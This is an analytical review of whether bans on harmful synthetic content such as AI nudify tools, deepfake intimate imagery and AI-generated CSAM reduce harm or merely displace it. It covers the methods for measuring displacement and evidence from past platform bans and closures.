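# Do Platform Bans on Harmful Synthetic Content Reduce Harm or Displace It?

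## What is banned, and who can ban it

Synthetic content is text, imagery, audio or video that a generative AI model has produced or altered. Platforms, app stores, search engines, AI companies and legislatures ban some kinds of it, including fake nudes of real people, sexual images of children, cloned voices used in phone scams, and fake footage of politicians. The bans go back at least to 2018, when Reddit closed a large forum for face-swapped pornography, and they have multiplied since image generators became cheap and realistic in 2022. A ban may make the content disappear, but it may also send the people who make it or look for it elsewhere. Researchers call the activity that moves displacement, and it can be as large as the activity the ban stopped or only a small fraction of it.

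Most of the evidence concerns synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is sexual images or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. It is often made from an ordinary clothed photograph, and the target is usually a woman or a girl. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, includes semi-nude depictions in its definition. AI-generated CSAM is child sexual abuse material made or altered with AI. Some of it places children from existing abuse images in new scenes, and some is made from innocent pictures.

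The law treats synthetic nudes of adults and AI-generated CSAM differently, and moderators must too. A synthetic nude of an adult is abusive when the adult did not consent, which a moderator cannot tell from the image. AI-generated CSAM is illegal in most countries whatever the circumstances, so the rule is simple, but it makes models hard to test. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) compares what American law allows the public, AI companies, reporting hotlines and the police to do. Of these, only the police may generate such material, even to find out whether a model can produce it. Companies that want to check their own models therefore test harmless stand-ins or do not test at all.

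A nudify tool is a website, app or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image. Every such tool uses a generative model, and the important question for a ban is who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send in requests. An open-weight model is one that people can download, run and modify without its maker's involvement. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), so a capability that one company withholds may soon be available for download from another.

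An adapter is a small add-on file that lets an existing image or video model depict a particular person, style or act. It is also called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the technique used to make it. A model hub is a website where people share and download models and adapters. Hugging Face and Civitai are the best known.

### From the developer to the viewer

Suppose a teenager turns a classmate's yearbook photograph into a fake nude that the rest of the school can see. Several companies and individuals had to act, or fail to act, before that could happen.

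The first party able to impose a ban is the developer that trained the underlying model. If the model is closed, the developer can refuse a request, suspend the account behind it or withdraw image editing altogether, and the change reaches every user at once. A developer that publishes the weights has to restrict the model before release, by leaving sexual images out of the training data or by using further training to remove the ability to generate them. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion model in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual output. As Kamachee, Casper and colleagues recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), anyone who had downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and nobody could effectively enforce the terms. The developer also can't monitor what people do with a downloaded model, which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management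 Framework* (2026) lists among the main risks of open release. This makes displacement hard to measure as well as hard to prevent. If a ban drives people off a website and they carry on with a downloaded model at home, no company's records will show it.

The weights pass from the developer to a model hub, which can take down a model or an adapter. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, point out that a model is both content and a tool, because it can reproduce material from its training data and people can use it in ways that neither its maker nor the hub foresaw. Deleting an adapter that imitates a particular woman prevents all the pictures that later visitors would have made with it, whereas deleting a picture removes only that picture. Earlier visitors may still have copies of the adapter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*,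 judge that removal from hubs is a significant barrier to many casual users, but that motivated users can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

Somebody then modifies the model or makes an adapter for it, usually on a private computer. No platform governs that step. A hub can refuse to host the result, and a legislature can make the act a crime, but neither can delete the file from someone's computer. People with enough skill can then make images for themselves without a commercial tool. ISD found that platform restrictions and attempts to cut off payment largely do not reach this route.

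The teenager probably lacks the skill and uses a nudify tool. Its operator is unlikely to ban anything but depends on other firms: an app store, an advertising network, a payment company, a host and a sign-in service. Each can withdraw its service, and a ban at this step removes the easy interface but leaves the underlying model available. Of 181 nudify websites that ISD surveyed in March 2026, about 58 percent relied on Cloudflare for content delivery and protection against attack, apparently without the company's knowledge. Because there are so few suppliers, a handful of decisions could interrupt a large share of the market, at least for a while, though modern web software lets operators switch suppliers quickly. A single model can also have several interfaces. When X limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers in January 2026, free users could still reach the same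 model through Grok's own website and app (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026).

The teenager then posts the image to a social network, a forum, a group chat or a site that specialises in such material. Whoever runs the service can delete the image, suspend the account or close the community where it appeared. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, whereas Reddit's 2018 ban closed a community. Closing a community removes its images and also the place where experienced members teach newcomers. Private chats are harder to moderate because their members may be the only people who know what is in them.

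Search engines can remove a page from their results (deindexing) or rank it lower (demotion). The page stays online, but fewer people come across it. The size of the effect depends on how many visitors arrive through search. The ten most popular nudify sites in ISD's survey received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026, a quarter of them from unpaid search results and just over half from people who went straight to the site. A perfect search ban would have directly affected about a quarter of those visits. Its full effect might be larger, since some people who now go straight to a site must have first found it through a search engine, but the traffic figures don't measure this.

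The viewer is the last link in the chain. The general public may not legally access CSAM, so viewing it is banned as well as making it. Laws on synthetic NCII of adults mostly don't cover viewers. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 American states and found that the vast majority target individuals who create, solicit or spread the images. The classmate in the photograph is not part of the chain, so once she learns of the image, she can only report it and wait for someone else to act.

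Legislatures can intervene at any of these steps, but in the United States they have rarely targeted the technology. Only five of the 63 state laws do so explicitly, and those five differ in what they forbid. Tennessee's law covers software designed to make such images, while Arkansas's lets the attorney general sue the provider of a generator that someone has used to make them. A nudify tool that nobody has used yet could therefore violate Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. Minnesota passed a law against nudification services in May 2026, Britain has made it a crime to supply nudification tools, and the European Union has its own ban on them.

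### A rule, its enforcement, and a closure

News reports use "ban" for three acts with different consequences. A company may publish a rule, it may enforce a rule by deleting content or suspending users, or a whole service may shut down. A shutdown can happen because the owner gives up, a court orders it, or a supplier withdraws, as happened to the deepfake site MrDeepFakes in May 2025.

A platform can have a rule for a long time without enforcing it much. YouTube forbids links to sexually explicit sites, yet the ten leading nudify sites received 1.8 million visits from YouTube over three months, according to ISD. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, but some models that broke this rule stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them, according to 404 Media reporting cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

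A platform can also block content before it has a rule against it. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Its chief executive first proposed leaving the model up with more warnings and without the one-click demonstration, but Gorwa and Veale report that the staff then blocked access completely.

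These distinctions determine what a before-and-after comparison can show. A researcher who measures from the day a ban was announced, when enforcement began months later or never, will find no change and may conclude that bans do not displace anyone. Even enforcement can be hard to observe from outside. ISD searched the Apple and Google app stores for nudify apps in March 2026 and found many; the same search terms returned none in June. ISD infers that the stores acted, which seems right, but they could have either deleted the apps or hidden them from those searches. A closure leaves less doubt about what was removed. It also forces out all users at once, including people who had broken no enforced rule, so findings about closures may not apply to the deletion of single items.

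### Two positions

One view is that bans only move the problem, because they do nothing to reduce demand and little to limit the means of supply. Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published. An operator who loses one domain name can register another, and some already run several sites, apparently as insurance. Ding and colleagues describe prevention today as a game of whack-a-mole, in which one image, model or app comes down and another soon takes its place. They conclude that interventions should be coordinated across the whole chain, not that bans are useless. If users leave a moderated platform for an unmoderated one, or for their own computers, the ban may also hide the activity from investigators and researchers without reducing it.

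The opposing view is that added difficulty stops many people even when determined users get through. Kamachee and colleagues defend it against the claim that safeguards are pointless once one unsafe model is in circulation, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They stress that a substantial fraction of perpetrators are teenagers, many with little technical skill, and that a teenager who would upload a photo to a website on impulse may not spend an evening learning to run a model. They also cite a study of online piracy, which found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, although anyone who looked hard enough could still find the pirated copies.

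The piracy comparison is helpful up to a point. Someone who gives up on pirating a film can buy it, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. That person may therefore search harder than the pirate did, or may lose interest, and the piracy data don't show which. A single fake image can also harm its subject for years, whereas a pirated copy costs the studio at most one sale.

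Much of the disagreement is about how determined users are and how much of the harm the determined ones cause. If a few skilled producers supply a large audience, as may be the case with fakes of celebrities, discouraging casual users would leave most of the harm in place. But it might prevent nearly all of the harm when the abuser is a classmate with a phone, so both sides could be right about different victims of the same tool.

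### Other synthetic content

Nearly all the research on whether bans displace synthetic content concerns sexual imagery. One likely reason is that forums, model hubs and nudify sites leave public traces that researchers can count before and after a ban. A fraudulent phone call in a cloned voice leaves at most a recording, and victims are often too embarrassed to tell anyone. Bengio and colleagues describe documented cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and a study in which listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. They also report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such crimes remain limited. Without a count of the fraud, researchers cannot tell whether a ban on a voice-cloning service reduced it or moved it to a competitor.

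The results for sexual imagery may not apply to fraud or election fakes. Fraudsters work for money and can treat a ban as a business expense, which suggests that making fakes harder to produce or post would deter a smaller share of them than of teenagers. An election fake must spread before the vote to affect it, so a ban that delays it until afterwards could prevent most of the damage, even if every copy later appeared elsewhere. Both predictions are conjectures based on motive, and nobody has yet tested them with the kind of before-and-after measurement that exists for sexual deepfakes.

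## How to tell reduction from displacement

Suppose a forum for fake nudes carries 1,000 posts a week until its owner bans them, and 300 a week afterwards. Over the same months, a rival forum grows from 500 posts a week to 900. Suppose also that both forums were already growing, and that without the ban the first would have reached 1,100 posts a week and the second 700. The ban then reduced the first forum's weekly posts by 800 and increased the second's by 200, a gain equal to a quarter of the loss. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 700 and a gain of 400, which would make it seem that more than half of the lost activity had moved.

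An estimate of what would have happened without the ban is a counterfactual. Let S be the fall at the banned place and G the gain elsewhere, both measured against the counterfactual. Then:

displacement ratio = G / S

net reduction = S − G

In the example, the ratio is 0.25 and the net reduction is 600 posts a week. A ratio of 1 means that everything moved, and a ratio above 1 means that the ban increased the total, which could happen if the publicity attracted newcomers. Knowing both numbers helps because a ratio of 0.25 could mean a net reduction of 600 posts or of six.

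Sometimes G is negative because places outside the ban also improve. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. Burglars who hear that the police are watching one street may avoid the next street too. Similarly, a forum owner may tighten the forum's rules after a competitor loses its host. The ratio is then below zero, and the net reduction is larger than S.

These formulas descend from one for street crime, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ), which Bowers and Johnson (2003) introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*. They insisted that nobody can blame a prevention scheme for displacement unless crime fell in the area it targeted. If S is zero, a rise next door must have some other cause. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, part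 of a guide for American police, gives the calculation as:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes in the target area, where the police acted, D is the number in a buffer zone around it, and C is the number in a comparison area. The letters b and a stand for before and after. If the comparison area is used as the counterfactual, the expected count in the target area is Rb × Ca/Cb, and the WDQ equals −G/S. Because of the minus sign, a positive WDQ means diffusion and a negative one means displacement.

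The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies this to a deprived neighbourhood in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the buffer zone, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the comparison area. S is therefore about 104 and G about −27, for a net reduction of about 131 crimes. The WDQ is 0.26. (The guide prints 0.411, but that is a slip, since its own counts give the lower figure.)

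Quotients are awkward to use in statistics. In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) concluded that nobody could construct confidence intervals for the WDQ, and built a measure based on differences instead. S − G is also more practical as the headline figure because, when S is small, an error of a few posts can swing the ratio from strong displacement to strong diffusion while barely changing the net reduction.

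### What happened with street crime

People who think bans are futile are in effect predicting a ratio close to 1. Critics of crime prevention made the same prediction about burglary and drug dealing, and criminologists have tested it for decades. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, cameras and street closures. Of the 574 checks for side effects in these evaluations, 26 percent found displacement and 27 percent found diffusion of benefits. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. In those, when crime moved to nearby areas, less moved than the measure had prevented.

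In a later review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) combined the results of 16 studies of police work concentrated on small areas, such as patrols of crime hotspots. Crime fell significantly where the police acted. Crime in the surrounding areas showed no significant change overall, though the trend leaned towards a decrease there too (diffusion of benefits).

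The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that the 26 percent is the share of checks in which two reviewers saw evidence "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved. An unrelated rise in crime next door would also have qualified. The center's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that nearly half of the checks tested whether crime had moved to another place, and 23 percent of those found such evidence. A change of method is arguably more relevant to generative models, since it is the closest parallel to a person who loses a nudify website and learns to run a model at home, but only 49 checks tested for it, so that finding is among the least supported.

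When crime doesn't move elsewhere, the usual explanation is that offenders know a limited number of places and techniques, and that many of them aren't very committed. The guide describes a crackdown on street prostitution in London, after which many of the women gave up the trade instead of moving to another district. They had taken it up because it was an easy way to earn money, and the crackdown made it harder. Offenders with an addiction or a criminal career are more likely to adapt.

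Only some of this applies to the internet. Distance protects the next neighbourhood from burglars, but people can switch forums in seconds, and members of a closing forum can tell each other where to meet. Casual users still have to hear about the new site and trust it with a credit card or a photograph. The reviews give good reason to doubt that all the activity moves, but they don't provide a ratio that can be applied to deepfakes.

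### From posts to harm

Even complete displacement can be an improvement if the activity moves somewhere less damaging, a point that Bowers and colleagues credit to a 1990 review. The activity can also move somewhere worse, and counting posts won't show which has happened.

For a fake nude, it helps to separate the harm done when somebody makes the image, when strangers see it, and when people who know the victim see it. Most people would say that making the image wrongs her even if nobody else ever looks at it. Strangers seeing it adds to that harm, and classmates or colleagues seeing it does a different kind of harm because she has to face them the next day.

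In a hypothetical example, a public forum carries 1,000 posts, each with 200 viewers. The forum closes, and 600 posts appear in small private groups, each with 50 viewers. Posts fall by 40 percent, and views fall by 85 percent, from 200,000 to 30,000. So far, the ban looks more effective when measured by views, which are closer to harm than posts are.

Now suppose one in a hundred viewers on the public forum knew the person in the picture, but one in ten viewers in the private groups do, because the groups' members come from the same schools and workplaces as that person. Views by acquaintances would then have risen by half.

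| | Public forum, before | Private groups, after | Change | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 600 | −40% | 0.6 |
| Views | 200,000 | 30,000 | −85% | 0.15 |
| Views by people who know the victim | 2,000 | 3,000 | +50% | 1.5 |

One ban thus has three displacement ratios, and a campaigner on either side could quote an accurate one. To decide whether harm fell, somebody has to weigh the rows against each other. Let m be the harm of making one image, v the harm of one view, and k the extra harm when the viewer knows the victim. The change in total harm is then:

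−400m − 170,000v + 1,000k

Harm increases only if k is greater than 0.4m + 170v, meaning that one acquaintance seeing the image would have to add more harm than 170 strangers seeing it and two-fifths of the harm of making it combined. That seems quite possible for a fifteen-year-old whose classmates are in the group. For an actress, hardly any of the viewers would know her personally in either setting, so the last row would be close to zero and the ban would look like a clear success.

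The sum is crude, since the fiftieth classmate to see an image probably adds less harm than the first. The bigger problem is that researchers can usually count posts and sometimes estimate views, but they almost never know who the viewers are. A measured fall in posts or views is still useful, but inferring a fall in harm from it requires an assumption about the audience.

### Building a counterfactual

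The opening example assumed that the two forums would have reached 1,100 and 700 posts. A researcher has to estimate such numbers, and one widely used method is synthetic control. Economists first used it in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy. Abadie (2021) explains how it works in *Using Synthetic Controls*.

The researcher starts with the series that the ban affected, such as weekly posts on one forum, and a "donor pool" of similar series that it did not affect. She gives each donor a weight. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to 1. A computer then searches for the weights that make the weighted average of the donors resemble the banned forum as closely as possible before the ban. She keeps those weights fixed and applies them to the donors' figures after the ban. The result is the counterfactual, and the estimated effect in week t is the gap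 between it and the real figure:

effect(t) = Y₁(t) − [w₂Y₂(t) + w₃Y₃(t) + …]

Y₁ is the banned forum, Y₂, Y₃ and so on are the donors, and the w's are their weights. Abadie's running example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per head in West Germany. The synthetic West Germany is 42 percent Austria, 22 percent the United States, 16 percent Japan, 11 percent Switzerland and 9 percent the Netherlands. It tracked the real country closely for the three decades before reunification. Anyone who thinks Japan is a poor comparison can see its weight, remove it and rerun the analysis.

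The restriction on the weights is a problem when the banned forum was the largest of its kind, because no weighted average of smaller forums can match its size. Researchers can compare growth rates instead of totals, but weekly growth is noisier, and the noise can produce a good fit by chance, especially when the record before the ban is short.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researcher runs placebo tests. She treats each donor in turn as if it were the banned forum, builds a synthetic version of it from the other donors, and measures how much the fit worsens after the date of the ban. If the fit worsens far more for the banned forum than for the donors, the ban probably had an effect. The p-value is the share of all the forums, including the banned one, whose fit worsened at least as much as the banned forum's.

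With ten forums, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10, however large the effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) had this problem with one of the three forums they studied in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. With fewer than 20 units, the test has no power at the conventional 0.05 level, as Lei and Sudijono (2024) point out in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*. The original Basque study had 17. Lei and Sudijono propose leaving out two units at a time instead of one, which increases the number of comparisons to roughly the square of the number of units and so gives a finer scale of p-values. A result of p = 0.10 from ten forums should therefore not count as a failure to find an effect, but it isn't strong evidence of one either. The size of the gap is more informative.

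The standard test also treats every forum as equally likely to have been banned. But platforms are presumably more likely to ban a community that has just become large or notorious, and such a community might have changed even without a ban.

The method requires that the ban not affect the donors, but displacement can violate this requirement. Suppose a donor with a weight of 0.4 receives 100 posts from users who left the banned forum. The counterfactual then rises by 40 posts, and the researcher overstates S by 40. Abadie advises dropping donors that the event may have affected, or at least working out which way they bias the result. But dropping them makes the comparison worse, because the forums most likely to receive displaced users are also the ones most like the banned forum. One compromise is to use sections of the same websites devoted to other material as donors, though a general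 influx of new users could increase posting there too, and the researcher would then underestimate G.

Users who see a ban coming may leave before it starts, so the "before" data already include part of its effect. Researchers can account for this by moving the start date back to a time when nobody expected the ban. Backdating also tests the method. When Abadie moved the date of German reunification back to 1980 in his analysis, real and synthetic West Germany still diverged only around 1990. A gap that opened in 1983 would have been a reason to distrust the method.

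### Where the counts mislead

Growth can be mistaken for displacement even in a careful study. Image generators have improved quickly, so a forum section for AI fakes might outgrow every other section of its site even without a ban. If the donor sections all cover older kinds of pornography, the counterfactual will be too low and the difference will look like migration. It helps to check whether the gap opens abruptly at the ban or widens steadily, and whether it also appears on sites that the banned forum's users had no reason to join. Growth can also hide a ban's success, because a total that is higher a year after the ban may still be lower than it would have been without it.

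Reports of harmful content can rise because companies search for it more, even if the amount of content stays the same. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of suspected child sexual abuse material from American companies, received 67,000 reports connected with AI in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025, a twenty-two-fold rise. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* attributes 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to a single account, Amazon AI Services, and says they contained no actionable information. Amazon explained in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that it scans public web data for known abuse material before training models on it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites Bloomberg's reporting that all of Amazon's reports flagged known images of real victims. The reports' only connection with AI was that an AI company had found the images.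 Without Amazon's, about 400,000 reports remain, which is still six times the 2024 total, though some of that increase may also come from companies searching more. Anyone who used the raw totals to evaluate a ban that began in January 2025 would have concluded that it backfired.

Web traffic figures count visits, and a ban can change how often each person visits. Suppose a nudify site has 10,000 users who each visit five times a month, for a total of 50,000 visits. When the site closes, 6,000 of them give up. The other 4,000 each try three replacement sites, visiting each one five times a month, while they look for one that works. Traffic rises by 20 percent, to 60,000 visits, although the number of users has fallen by 60 percent. Counts of forum accounts have a similar problem, because someone who moves to another forum and registers under a new name can be counted as a new user.

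Activity that moves into closed groups isn't counted. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the same warning about street crime: offenders may move to places that supply no data, or switch to offences that victims seldom report. The measured G is therefore a minimum, and the measured net reduction is a maximum. A researcher can still calculate how much hidden activity would cancel the measured reduction. In the opening example S was 800 and the visible G was 200, so the ban reduced the total as long as fewer than 600 posts a week moved into private chats. Whether 600 is plausible depends on the community, but asking that is more useful than asking whether any activity moved there, since some almost certainly did.

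Finally, synthetic control can't separate the effects of events that happen close together. If a new law, a forum closure and the release of a better image generator all fall in the same week, it estimates only their combined effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had to treat a vote in Congress and the closure of MrDeepFakes a week later as one event. More data from the same sites would not separate the two. A researcher would need a place that experienced only one of them, such as a country where the law didn't apply but whose users had relied on the forum.

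## What bans on other harmful communities and services did

Researchers have studied many more bans on hate forums, piracy sites and cyberattacks for hire than bans on synthetic content. They still disagree about whether such bans work, and *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (2025) describes the earlier findings as inconsistent. (Deplatforming means shutting a person, group or site out of a service it relied on.) Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers looked. Those who used data from one platform have tended to find that the ban worked there, while those who followed users to other sites have found anything from a large reduction to none.

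### On the platform that imposed the ban

In June 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum where members posted photographs of overweight people for ridicule, and by August it had closed a smaller forum devoted to racist abuse of Black people. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, used everything posted on Reddit that year. They matched each of about 25,500 members of the two forums with a user who had a similar posting history and visited some of the same other forums, but was not an active member of either banned forum.

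After the ban, 21 percent of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10 percent of their matches. For the racist forum, the figures were 19 and 16 percent. Members who stayed on Reddit posted about as often as their matches, but their use of hate words fell relative to their matches by 91 percent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 percent for the racist forum. These declines were measured using short word lists that the researchers checked by hand. Longer lists generated by a program gave declines of 82 and 59 percent.

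Part of the decline was automatic, because members had used these words mostly in the two forums that no longer existed. Members of r/fatpeoplehate at least doubled their posting in 1,201 other Reddit forums, and members of the racist forum did so in 275. But neither these newcomers nor the forums' existing users began to use significantly more hate words. Members also opened replacement forums, but Reddit closed some of these and the rest died out within weeks.

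All of these measurements come from Reddit itself. The researchers also found 1,536 of r/fatpeoplehate's usernames on Voat, a rival site where users had rebuilt both forums. They concluded that the ban had worked for Reddit but had probably not made the internet safer or less hateful. That may be too pessimistic. They had a good estimate of the decline on Reddit, but they didn't measure how much people posted on Voat, so they had almost no estimate of the increase elsewhere.

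*Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) had the same limitation. Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, studied six operations in which Facebook removed several hundred leading members of a hate organisation at once. The date of each operation depended on when investigators had enough evidence, so audiences whose leaders were still on Facebook could serve as the comparison group. The sample contained 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the leaders' posts.

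These people saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day before the removals and almost half a post fewer afterwards, a fall of about a tenth. Their exposure fell even when Thomas and Wahedi left out the leaders' own posts, which suggests that the audience did not look for replacements on Facebook. The exception was the leaders' closest followers, who viewed and posted more hateful material after the removals in data covering 44 days, but less in data covering 73 days.

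Thomas and Wahedi take the initial backlash as evidence that these followers had no other meeting place ready, because people who could join their leaders elsewhere would have had less reason to look for hate on Facebook. This is plausible, but the data cover only Facebook, and followers who were angry there could have joined another site on the same day.

### Following the users out

r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, a forum for men who believe that their looks condemn them to loneliness, both moved from Reddit to websites of their own. Reddit closed r/Incels in November 2017 and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after.

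When r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved to new sites, the number of daily posts immediately fell by 55 percent of the earlier daily average for r/The_Donald and 73 percent for r/Incels. These estimates come from fitting one straight line to the daily number of posts before the move and another to the number afterwards, then measuring the gap between the lines on the day of the move. The drops were large, but posting on both new sites then grew.

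Over the whole period, however, Trump's supporters wrote about 2.7 million posts on their new site, compared with 3.0 million on Reddit in the previous 120 days. The incels wrote about 411,000, compared with 358,000, although gaps in the archive of Reddit posts may explain some of that increase. The number of people who posted fell by more than half in both groups, from 80,000 to 38,500 for r/The_Donald and from 18,000 to 2,300 for r/Incels.

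Assuming both forums would have continued on Reddit along the trend lines that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted, the displacement ratio for posts over the four months is roughly 0.8 for r/The_Donald and 0.6 for r/Incels. The r/Incels ratio is lower because that forum had been growing quickly. The protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 increased posting on the new Trump site, so 0.8 probably overstates the displacement.

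Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed people who kept the same username after the move, 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels, and found that on average they posted less than before. Fewer people wrote nearly as many posts after the bans because those who moved had already been much more active than other members. Those from r/The_Donald had written an average of 127 posts in their last 120 days on Reddit, compared with 37 for all members.

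When the Trump forum moved, the share of posts that Google's text-rating software scored as toxic rose by 42 percent among those mentioning favourite targets such as Democrats and leftists. People who kept their usernames became more toxic too, so the increase didn't come only from milder members staying behind. There was no significant change among the incels.

When the toxic share of posts rises by 42 percent, the number of toxic posts falls only if posting falls by more than 30 percent. Posting on the Trump forum fell by more than that at first, then recovered while the toxic share declined. Over the four months, the drop in posting and the rise in the toxic share may have roughly cancelled out. Most of the benefit probably came from having fewer participants and losing access to Reddit's huge audience of potential recruits.

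That benefit is smaller if the missing members went somewhere else. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed each community to a single website, so they could not tell members who moved to a different one from members who quit. A later study of Parler, a social network popular with the far right, avoided this problem. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and the network was offline until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used records from people whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their browsing. The records included visits to ten alternative networks, even by people who read without posting.

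They compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks instead. The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones, while the chance of visiting another fringe network rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. The displacement ratios are therefore about 1.5 and 0.9. They are approximate because someone who visits two networks in a day counts only once in the combined total. Overall use of fringe networks did not change significantly.

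Parler's closure is close to a worst case because it came during weeks of extraordinary political tension, when its rivals were already running and open to anyone. People who move to a new platform after a ban may also be more likely to stay there. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, studied people who joined Gettr, an alternative to Twitter. Those whom Twitter had banned were more likely to stay on Gettr than those who still had accounts on both, though the two groups posted similar material.

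Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment of individuals, was cut off by the companies it relied on to stay online rather than banned by a host platform. In August 2022 a member sent armed police to the home of a Canadian trans activist by falsely reporting that she had committed murders. She started a campaign on Twitter, and over the next two months several companies stopped protecting the forum from attack, cancelled its web addresses or refused to carry its traffic. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had already been collecting the forum's public posts for years, so *No Easy Way Out* (2023) could compare activity before and after the companies acted.

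Kiwi Farms was unreachable for about a week in September and another in October. During these outages its members talked in its Telegram channels, and on some days the forum and the channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the campaign. Members went back once the forum returned. Posting on its main rival did not increase significantly. At the end of 2022, posts, active users and visits to Kiwi Farms were all about half their earlier level. The forum later regained its former activity for a time, then moved mainly to the dark web in the middle of 2023.

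Vu and colleagues report that 87 percent of casual users and half of the core members left. The difference is less striking than it sounds because the casual group includes everyone outside the most active 9 percent who had posted at any time since 2013. Many of those people had probably lost interest years before anyone tried to close the forum.

The campaign also drew attention to Kiwi Farms. Web searches for the forum rose sevenfold when the security company Cloudflare dropped it, and nearly 1,500 new members posted in the following months. For the first two weeks their posts were two to two and a half times as toxic as usual. Vu and colleagues had no data on harassment outside the forum, so they couldn't tell whether its victims were safer.

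### Services for sale

A nudify tool is more like a shop than a forum. The closest parallel may be the booter, a website that sells denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood someone's website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters cost a few dollars a month and require hardly any skill, and the police believe many of their customers are minors.

In December 2022 police forces from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands seized the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues helped the police monitor the market and logged visits to the seized addresses. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) uses these logs and four independent counts of attacks.

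After the first operation, 23 of the 48 booters never came back. The other 25 reopened at new addresses, half of them within 19 hours, but the new addresses got 80 to 90 percent less traffic than the old ones. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent and recovered within about six weeks. The drop probably overstates the operation's effect, since attacks often decline around Christmas. After the second operation, all 11 booters returned, and the number of attacks did not change significantly.

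The booters seized in the first operation lost most of their visitors, but those visitors, or other people, were soon launching as many attacks as before. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that customers found other methods. The two largest booters, which by their own count carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both operations. Judged by traffic figures alone, the first operation would have looked like a lasting success, and a study of nudify sites that relies on web traffic could overstate a ban's effect in the same way.

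Sex advertising in the United States recovered in a similar way. In March 2018 Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a package of laws against sex trafficking. Within about two weeks Craigslist had withdrawn its personal ads and the Department of Justice had seized Backpage, the largest site of its kind. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared cities where the two sites had been popular with cities where they had been less so. According to Goldman's summary, *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022), the number of ads recovered, but they were spread over more sites, most of them abroad and still open to American customers. Zeng and colleagues also looked for offline changes, including in prostitution arrests and violence against women, and found none that they could attribute to the closures.

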